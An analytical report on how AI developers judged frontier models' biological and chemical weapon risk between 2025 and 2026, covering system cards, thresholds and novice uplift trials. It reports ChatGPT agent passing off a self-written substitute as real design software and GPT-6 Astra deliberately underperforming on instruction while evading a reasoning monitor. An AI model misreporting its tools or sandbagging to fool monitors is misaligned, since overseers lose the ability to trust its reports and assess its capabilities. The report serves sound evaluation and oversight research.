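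On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combines deep research's web searches with the ability to operate a browser and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the product as High in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It was the first product OpenAI had classified this way, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025).

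### New evidence or a new burden of proof

OpenAI ran the same four automated biology tests on ChatGPT agent as it had on o3 three months earlier.

| Test | o3 in April | ChatGPT agent in July | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Above 20% in every category | Above 20% in every category | None given |
| SecureBio virology questions | Above the average | No higher than earlier models | Average 40% |
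| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 43% at best | Below 42%, but the highest of the models compared | Median 42%, consensus 54% |
| Gryphon tacit-knowledge set | Between the two baselines | Between the two baselines | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% |

The only improvement OpenAI pointed to was on ProtocolQA. In April, the helpful-only o3 with browsing had scored one point above the median scientist on this test. By July, OpenAI had done more to remove contamination, and o3's score had fallen below the median. ChatGPT agent beat o3's corrected score but was also below the median, and so below the score OpenAI had published for o3 in April. The troubleshooting result that had most clearly supported a High classification was gone by the time OpenAI first called a model High.

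The card also contained kinds of evidence that the o3 card lacked. Eight members of SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of the agent. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks but better on those that require finding and combining several sources. It got four of ten such questions from the World-Class Biology test right, while o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model, because equally good models tend to fail on different questions. The agent did no better than o3 on the VCT questions it tried.

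SecureBio's results on tasks that require tools were mixed. The agent completed one DNA-design task almost perfectly, but when it could not install a piece of design software, it wrote a substitute and presented the output as the real tool's. A novice would have had trouble noticing the substitution. For part of the testing, the product seemed to stop working as an agent and answered after about 15 seconds of reasoning, so some of its scores probably understate its abilities.

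Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with the helpful-only version. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's errors could delay even someone with some experience by months and cost them thousands of dollars. The experts saw a resourceful, persistent novice as the real threat.

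This is closer to the High threshold than the opinion OpenAI published on deep research in February, that an average novice would not be "fully enabled". Losing several months would deter many people, but not everyone. However, neither the experts nor SecureBio measured how well novices did with the agent.

OpenAI's stated reason was that recent models had already been close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together push a model past it. That is true, but the fixed 2021 baseline should already account for accumulated improvements. The argument suggests that OpenAI had in practice been judging models partly against their predecessors.

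The verdict therefore seems to have changed more because OpenAI shifted the burden of proof than because the evidence changed. The agent's ability to combine sources was a modest advance. In April, OpenAI treated o3, which was near the threshold, as below it because the company had not shown that the model was above it. By July, OpenAI required proof that a model was below the threshold, and it treated the agent, a similar model, as above because it lacked that proof. Under the July rule, OpenAI would probably have classified o3 as High too.

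The LessWrong commentary *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* also finds that the agent performed much like o3 on the tests, but considers it more important that, for the first time, OpenAI's claim that a product was safe depended on its safeguards and not only on the model's lack of dangerous capabilities. *Risky Business*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), praises OpenAI for choosing the higher classification without definitive evidence and presents the approach as a model for other developers.

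The precaution is sensible, but it makes the label less informative. A High rating under this rule means that OpenAI could not rule out the capability, which was already true of o3. The *GPT-5* system card used nearly the same wording for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of OpenAI's next main model, including the admission that there was no definitive evidence.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

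Google DeepMind and xAI had similar evidence and reached more reassuring conclusions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had outscored most virologists on the VCT, but Google DeepMind concluded that the model did not "consistently or completely" get users through the key bottlenecks.

Google DeepMind's phrase sets a demanding standard. A model that got one user in ten past a bottleneck would not be providing consistent or complete help, but it could still greatly increase the number of people able to do harm. Low scores on Google DeepMind's six multiple-choice tests could have supported the conclusion only if the company had also argued that a dangerous model would score higher.

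xAI was much more direct about the scores in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025). It described Grok 4's biology capabilities as its area of highest concern and wrote that they "significantly exceed human expert baselines". With safeguards removed, the version for software developers scored 47% on BioLP-bench, against 38.4% for experts, and 60% on the text-only part of the VCT, against 22.1% for experts. The version in xAI's consumer product scored higher on the VCT questions, at 71%, possibly because it could search the web.

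xAI nevertheless assessed its models as "generally posing a low risk of enabling malicious use". The reason it gave was the strength of existing controls on the spread of weapons. In the card, this sentence directly follows a remark that xAI did not test radiological or nuclear capabilities, and those controls are a much better argument about nuclear material than about biology. For Grok 4 as a whole, xAI claimed low risk only with its safeguards in place, which included filters on biological and chemical weapons.

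xAI's position is therefore closer to OpenAI's in July than it first appears. Both companies had a model with expert-level scores and relied on safeguards to release it. xAI even cited Brent and McKelvey in support of the statement that frontier models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" to creating biological weapons, which goes further than OpenAI's admission that it lacked definitive evidence. But xAI did not relate Grok 4's scores to a capability threshold, so it had no verdict that a higher score could have changed.

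This means protection depends mostly on the filters, and xAI gave no figure for how well the biology filters worked. It did report that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of a large set of harmful requests, even when testers used jailbreaks. Those requests covered many kinds of crime, so protection on biology could be weaker than the average. On a separate test of harmful tasks that involve using tools, the model complied 14% of the time.

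### Anthropic's two thresholds

By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both treated their leading models as able to help novices with known weapons. The harder decisions were now about the next thresholds, which cover novel weapons and well-resourced groups.

Anthropic's two thresholds are CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with basic technical backgrounds, and is nearly the same as the old ASL-3 threshold without radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the world's few leading specialists, whose absence is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could go from design to deployment without recruiting one of these specialists.

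Anthropic has become less confident that its models are below the ASL-4 threshold. In May 2025, it said it could confidently rule out ASL-4 capabilities for Claude Opus 4. In November, it determined that Claude Opus 4.5 did not cross the equivalent threshold, then called CBRN-4, but the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) pointed out that a "however" followed. The same post objected that the threshold was partly defined by whether a model could raise a second-tier state weapons programme to first-tier level. A model could give a state a great deal of help without doing this.

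Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy then put less emphasis on tests that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic now publishes separate Risk Reports that cover all its models and their safeguards. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic explained that when its safeguards already keep the risk low, it may say less about whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer matters less to the overall assessment.

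That explanation is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a model, but it is less useful for working out what the model can do. It also makes the assessment depend on the safeguards working as well as the company believes.

Anthropic also reworded the CB-2 threshold in version 3.3 of its policy. The earlier description focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published terms. To meet the threshold under the new wording, a model must be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a substantive change.

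The wording matters because a model can help a team of experts a great deal without replacing any of them. Faster work and better odds of success would count towards crossing a threshold about assistance, but they count towards one about substitution only if the team can now do without the specialist. The new version is easier to test, since an evaluator can compare generalists who have the model with specialists, but it leaves out much of what uplift normally means.

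### Mythos 5: significant help, but below CB-2

Anthropic reached this combination of findings on 9 June 2026, when it released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is the public version, with extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to vetted partners.

A year after the release of Opus 4, Anthropic's verdict on known weapons was still precautionary. It treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, although it wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passed that threshold. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced teams of experts working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It also thought the model might already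 be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

The strongest evidence for crossing CB-2 came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose, designing a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the designs, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

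Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that explanation, but six teams are too few to establish it. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. More importantly, every team had the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. The task may have rewarded broad planning more than detailed knowledge of the disease.

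The graders also estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, with an average of 72.5. If that is even roughly right, the model saved a great deal of time. But the graders made this estimate by looking at finished plans, and a control group of even two or three teams working without the model would have been a much better guide.

The other exercises with human experts had similar results. Two biology experts rated the model as at least comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and Deloitte's red-teamers found it more capable than Mythos Preview. Seven chemists with doctorates who used the model did significantly better than three who used only the internet, although the seven specialised in other areas. Reviewers also found arithmetic errors and estimates that changed when they asked again. The model presented invented numbers with the same confidence as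 numbers it had found, so users had to recalculate them to tell which were which.

Anthropic based its below-threshold verdict mainly on the model's weaknesses in open-ended ideation and in recovering from critical errors. Because CB-2 covers the entire process, including testing and deploying the result, this is the same kind of argument that Anthropic had made from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's critical failures.

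The argument is weaker for well-resourced teams than for novices, because such teams have scientists who can supply ideas, catch arithmetic errors and repeat a failed experiment. Anthropic needs to know whether such a team would still have to recruit a world-leading specialist to make up for the model's weaknesses. The crop exercise suggests that sometimes it may not have to, at least for planning.

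Anthropic responded to its doubts by adding safeguards. New classifiers on Fable 5 detect requests for frontier biology research and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while vetted users can apply for access to the full capabilities. These measures address misuse by customers, but CB-2 concerns well-resourced groups. Anthropic accepted that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of getting the unprotected model, for example by stealing it, but did not think such states were prioritising this. It rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any of its earlier models.

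### The verdicts that depend on Mythos 5

Anthropic has compared other models with its most capable ones. In May 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier of its models' capabilities. It considered Claude Sonnet 5 to be of limited help to people otherwise unable to develop these weapons, but again noted its uncertainty. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and noted that it was no more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1, so it released the model with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

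Comparing a model with a stronger one is a sounder way to rule out a capability than comparing it with a slightly weaker one, which Anthropic had partly done with Sonnet 4. If Mythos 5 is below CB-2 and another model is worse at everything relevant, that model must also be below CB-2. But any mistake about Mythos 5 carries over to the later verdicts, and a model that is weaker overall may still be stronger in some part of biology.

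*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later version, agrees that the model is unlikely to cross CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. Most of that evidence is the judgement of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers were also troubled that Anthropic had not disclosed any third-party assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other risks.

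The reviewers object to how one automated test elicited the model's abilities. In a task on modelling and designing RNA sequences, human participants had two to three hours, while the model could use one million tokens, the units of text that language models process. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the resources. At the reviewers' prices, the tokens cost $50 and the human time would cost $300 to $750, so a larger budget for the model would have been cheap. It is unclear how much a larger budget would have helped, and Anthropic could settle this by publishing scores at several budgets.

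### GPT-5.5 and the problem of refusals

OpenAI's models were also scoring well above experts by this point. In April 2026, SecureBio spent a week testing GPT-5.5 before its release. The model scored above the human experts on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, including two unpublished tests on molecular biology (56.2%) and high-concern human pathogens (64.7%).

Results on agentic tasks were less conclusive. GPT-5.5 outperformed the median human expert on a set of three computer-based tasks but set no records. On a longer protein-design workflow, it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. OpenAI had switched off its external filters for these tests, but the model still had its refusal training. Sometimes it declined a task and offered a safer alternative, but then gave much of the answer to the original request.

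Refusals like these make a capability score hard to interpret even when the tester excludes them from the score, because the model may refuse mainly the hardest questions. SecureBio thought the model's reluctance to give practical details probably made it less helpful to novices. SecureBio was more concerned about experienced people, who could use high-level advice on which problems to tackle and which design tools to choose.

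SecureBio's next assessment, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on every knowledge test and reached 68% on World-Class Biology. After OpenAI gave a limited group of organisations access in June 2026, SecureBio tested the model's safeguards with harmless prompts and high-risk ones that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%, and it answered 99% of the harmless ones. SecureBio and OpenAI may disagree about which prompts a model should refuse, and a single answer is far from enough to make a weapon, but 66% is well below the near perfection Heidecke had asked for a year earlier.

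### GPT-6 Astra and published pass marks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives an "indicative threshold" for every biology test, four for High and four for Critical. Critics had been requesting such thresholds since the o3 card. A model is Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI treated Astra as High but not Critical.

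The table gives Astra's scores. For the High tests, the figure in brackets counts every refusal as correct, which OpenAI uses as a cautious upper limit. For the Critical tests, the table gives the best score from any version of the model.

| Level | What the test measures | Indicative threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | VCT questions | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| High | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
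| High | Gryphon tacit-knowledge set | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| High | TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Critical | Predicting how well variants of a gene-carrying virus shell assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Critical | Predicting how small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Critical | Predicting laboratory measurements of virus–cell interactions | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Critical | Predicting mutations in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

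Astra exceeded three of the four High thresholds, though on the tacit-knowledge set it did so only after the adjustment. The adjustment is large there because Astra refused about 27% of the questions. It answered about 86% of the rest correctly, which is still above the threshold. OpenAI thought two of the tests might be saturated. It called the High classification precautionary and wrote that more laboratory studies might change it, so nearly 14 months after ChatGPT agent, the company still did not claim to know that its models were over the threshold for it.

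o3 would have crossed one of the four 2026 thresholds, scoring 43.8% on the VCT against a threshold of 31%. This makes OpenAI's below-High verdict of April 2025 look somewhat better, unless crossing one threshold is enough for a High classification. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI did classify as High, was also below the thresholds on ProtocolQA and the tacit-knowledge set. This is further evidence that the burden of proof had changed more than the models' abilities.

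On ProtocolQA, Astra scored 41.4%, about the same as the score OpenAI first published for o3, although models have improved greatly on nearly every other test. Models may really be weak at diagnosing failed experiments, but even good answers may also often fail to match the test's answer key. OpenAI described the test's 54% threshold as the experts' consensus score in 2025 and as their 80th percentile in 2026, without explaining the difference.

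The Critical verdict is easier to follow than any of OpenAI's earlier biology verdicts because readers can see both the score and the threshold. Astra came closest to the threshold on the virus-shell test, where a simple baseline using a freely available protein model scores 0.288. Astra covered about three quarters of the distance from that baseline to the threshold, but it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. It was much further from the threshold on the other three tests.

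These failures are weaker evidence of low risk if a dangerous model could also have failed the tests. OpenAI wrote that thresholds for the new tests were difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also named creative ideation as a bottleneck for Critical capability, but all four tests concern biological design and prediction. This omission would matter if an expert could create a novel threat by using the model for ideas and specialised software for the predictions.

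A test that OpenAI retired in the same card shows that a low score can be misleading. The model had to pick the one protein in a group of five that would bind to a target, and OpenAI had set the threshold at 30%. Astra scored 0%. Random guessing would score 20%, so the result reflects how the model approached the task more than its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI also found that a variable name had revealed to some earlier versions of the model how many answers were correct.

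OpenAI has said more than Anthropic in advance about what would cross the next threshold. It has published numerical cutoffs for four Critical tests that a later model will face, whereas Anthropic's CB-2 verdicts have depended mostly on experts' judgement of whether a model can replace a specialist. But three of the four tests were new in this card, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI set their cutoffs before it saw Astra's scores. OpenAI expects to revise the cutoffs and has not said how many a model must cross to count as Critical.

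In SecureBio's tests, Astra scored 57.8% on VCT, the highest score SecureBio had recorded, but its 61.6% on World-Class Biology was below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. On a test of whether a model's designs can get past DNA screening, the helpful-only version of Astra produced the first response to earn full marks for both the strategy and the result, though experts questioned whether it would be practical. In a similar SecureBio test in May 2025, none of Anthropic's models produced a design that both worked and got past the screening.

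Any low score in the card could also reflect deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it held back on the Critical tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Counting refusals as correct answers does not correct for deliberate errors, because they look the same as genuine ones.

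## Trials with novices, 2024 to 2026: do expert-level answers become laboratory success?

The verdicts in the OpenAI and Anthropic cards depended partly on a guess about how much of a model's knowledge an inexperienced person could use in a laboratory. In February 2026, researchers published two fairly large trials that checked this guess directly by giving people a model and measuring what they achieved. Novices with models often beat experts on difficult biology questions, but in a laboratory, novices with models completed the main tasks about as rarely as novices without them.

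### OpenAI's GPT-4 trial of January 2024

OpenAI's early trial tested written answers and involved no laboratory work. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone answered five research questions, one for each stage of creating a threat. Graders who did not know who had used the model scored the answers out of 10.

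GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 points for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI had compared the groups on many measures, so it set a stricter significance threshold for each one to avoid finding an effect by chance. It noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure. It also warned that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, while missing a real danger in a safety test can do far more harm, a concern that also applies to later null results.

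The experts appear to have gained more than the students, but the two groups used different models. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some time trying to get around its refusals. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, so the trial is weak evidence about real novices.

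OpenAI found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had thought. Because bioterrorism was still rare, it inferred that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck, but its trial could not test this. Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that OpenAI and RAND may both have overstated their reassuring conclusions, because they had studied only planning and access to information. The same objection applies to alarming results from written tests, which don't measure laboratory work either.

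### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the largest public trial to include laboratory work. Earlier laboratory studies had at most ten participants or were short. Luca Righetti, one of the new trial's two senior authors, had criticised OpenAI's o1-preview tests in 2024. According to METR (2026), the researchers ran the trial because o3 had outscored most virologists, but nobody knew whether such a model could help novices do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

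The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

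Both groups received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but no training in laboratory technique. Each task came with a goal but no procedure. Participants had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The group with models could use the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, without safety classifiers. The group also got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended.

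The researchers chose harmless tasks that use some of the same skills as making a virus from its genetic sequence. The "core sequence" consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Participants also had to measure liquids accurately and determine how much RNA a sample contained. The table shows how many people succeeded at each task, counting anyone who dropped out before succeeding as a failure.

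| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Cloning | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

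On the main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance, 5.2% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though the one for growing cells comes close. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the others, a significant difference.

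### What four finishers against five can show

The ratio for the core sequence is uncertain because only nine people completed it. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is to calculate the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}-\frac{1}{77}+\frac{1}{5}-\frac{1}{76}}\approx 0.65.$$

Dividing and multiplying the measured ratio by $e^{1.96\times 0.65}\approx 3.6$ then gives a 95% range of about 0.22 to 2.83. The researchers used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62. Anthropic's acceptable limit of 2.8 is just inside the first range and just outside the second.

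If the models made no difference, about half of the nine finishers would have come from each group. The more the models helped, the more finishers one would expect from the group that had them.

| True ratio | Finishers expected from the group with models, out of nine | Rough chance of seeing four or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no uplift) | 4.5 | 49% |
| 2 | 6.0 | 14% |
| 2.8 | 6.7 | 6% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 1% |

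The result fits "no uplift" best, but would not be very surprising if the models had doubled people's chances of success. An uplift of 2.8 is unlikely but possible. An uplift of 5, Anthropic's bar for significant added risk, is hard to reconcile with the result, at least for these models, participants and tasks. This is useful because Anthropic's own planning trials could not have produced a ratio of 5.

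A single participant could change these conclusions. If one more person with a model had finished, the simple method's range would have extended to 3.3, well above Anthropic's limit.

The researchers had expected many more people to complete the core sequence: 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, and at that rate, reliably detecting even a true doubling would take about 350 people per group.

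Because of the low completion rates, the researchers later fitted a statistical model to the pooled results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any improvement at about 86%.

This estimate makes better use of the data than the count of nine finishers, but it deserves some caution because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results. It also treats the five tasks as examples of one kind of work, even though models seem to have helped with some tasks much more than others.

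The figure of 1.4 also applies to one task, and a real project has many. If a project required three tasks in a row, and models made success at each 1.4 times as likely, independently of the others, the whole project would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. In practice, people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at others, which weakens this compounding. The statistical model's estimate for the core sequence was only 1.3, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35.

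### Where the models helped

Models seem to have been most useful for getting started. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are weaker evidence than they appear because they are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Still, participants with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

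Cloning was the only task on which the group with models had fewer successes, even though the researchers had chosen the models partly for their scores on cloning questions. Justen had also found that several models matched or beat experts on such questions. During the trial, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the others, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. The difference of two people could easily be chance, but there is no sign that expert-level answers to cloning questions led to more successful cloning.

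Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice may not notice the error until an experiment has failed, possibly after days of work.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to handle cells or what healthy ones look like, which is hard to convey in text. Participants with models could have sent them photographs of their experiments, but 40% never uploaded an image. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without became more confident that models would have helped.

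Poor use may partly explain why participants did not get more from the models. However, participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped much. Better training might have helped, but the trial did not compare different amounts of training.

More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. Five people completed all three core tasks with no model and no teacher. These results weaken the idea that the need for hands-on skill is an absolute barrier for novices. They also limit how much of a novice's success can be attributed to a model.

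### Who paid for the laboratory studies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, was one of the trial's three funders and had a representative on the advisory board. Staff from several developers helped with the study's design and operations. The researchers say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began and finalised their analysis plan before learning who was in which group, which made it harder for anyone to influence the result.

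A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave ten employees without laboratory experience a task involving bacteria. It also found no significant difference between those with a model and those with only the internet, though those with a model did slightly better. With ten people, the pilot could have detected only a very large effect.

OpenAI also tested in the laboratory whether a model could improve Gibson assembly, a standard method for joining pieces of DNA. This measures whether a model can contribute to biological research, and it is more relevant to helping trained scientists than to helping the novices described in the High threshold.

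### Novices on computer-based tasks

The other trial published in February came from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices computer-based biology tasks, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, using models for some questions and only the internet for others. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and programming experience, worked on longer tasks, and most completed only one.

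Participants could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but few people used it.

Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the VCT, their average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the 22.2% average of expert virologists. On an unpublished SecureBio test about human pathogens, it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The exception was a molecular biology test, on which they scored 25.3% and experts 32.5%.

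The study's headline figure, that people with models were "4.16× more accurate", is a ratio of odds, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to a little over 17% with them, so participants with models were about three and a half times as likely to be right. This is still a large improvement, and the lower end of its 95% range is well above no effect.

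Comparisons with experts are less reliable, because novices could spend much longer on each question. All the written tests depended on the same ten people, most of them on-site staff. Some of the study's participants had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, so they may have been better at using a chatbot than an ordinary novice.

On one longer virology task, people with access to models did no better than people without it. They averaged 53% and 58% respectively, a difference probably due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and suspected that this removed much of the models' advantage because nobody had to find it. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks came from help with finding information rather than understanding it. But the result is hard to interpret, because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part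 of the instructions.

Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with models. Anthropic's questions on biological weapons relied on the assumption that a novice with a model would do as well as the model alone. In these tests, novices failed to use much of the models' knowledge, even before any laboratory work began. However, people with models outscored the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult short questions.

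Most participants with models (89.6%) gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. This doesn't show that they got around the safeguards, because many of their questions may not have triggered any.

The two trials suggest that models help novices more on written work than in the laboratory. Answers that are probably right will raise someone's average on a test, but one wrong detail can make an experiment fail. The trials also differ in many other ways, so the gap between their results does not precisely measure how much less models help in the laboratory.

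### What the results mean for the earlier verdicts

The trials support the developers' general claim that benchmark scores overstate how much a model would help a novice. By the summer of 2025, models could outscore specialists on virology questions, but they gave novices at most a modest advantage in eight weeks of laboratory work.

The laboratory trial most directly supports the verdicts on o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, because participants could use both. It also supports the verdicts on o1-preview and o1 if these older models would have helped less than o3, which is likely. Its support for the verdicts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and deep research is more tentative, because neither was on the trial's list of models. Participants could switch between models, so nobody can separate the effect of o3 from that of Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

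The support also falls short of Anthropic's "sufficiently far away" standard, because the laboratory trial could not exclude an uplift very close to 2.8.

The participants also do not fully match the people the thresholds cover. Few had a university degree, while Anthropic's definition includes people with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. They had about 156 hours in the laboratory, could not study at home and had only curiosity and pay to motivate them. A determined person with some training might get more from a model. But the trial provided a laboratory and all the materials, and no participant had to combine the tasks into one project. These conditions made success easier for both groups, so it is unclear whether the uplift in a real attempt would be larger or smaller.

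Even a much larger trial with the same result would not show that the earlier cards had justified their verdicts. An inspector who approves a bridge without testing its cables may be right that the bridge is safe, but would also have approved one with weak cables.

OpenAI reached its September 2024 verdict on o1-preview without any tests on novices, so the published results could have looked the same even if the model had greatly helped beginners in a laboratory. The verdict on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had better support at the time because Anthropic had run a planning trial.

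The laboratory trial also does not show that Anthropic was wrong to take the precaution of releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, because in May 2025 the company did not have this evidence and could not rule out that the model would give substantial help. Even if it had, a null result with so few participants finishing might not have changed the decision.

The evidence is also ageing, since by October 2026 nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models released that year. Hindustan Times reported that the latest models were scoring 55% to 61% on the VCT, compared with o3's 43.8%. Higher scores may mean fewer of the plausible but wrong answers that held participants back, but the trial found little connection between good benchmark results and success at cloning.

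In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. It is plausible that the risk would rise less than the uplift, because novices account for only part of that risk and lack more than laboratory skill. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the 2025 results and each other's estimates.
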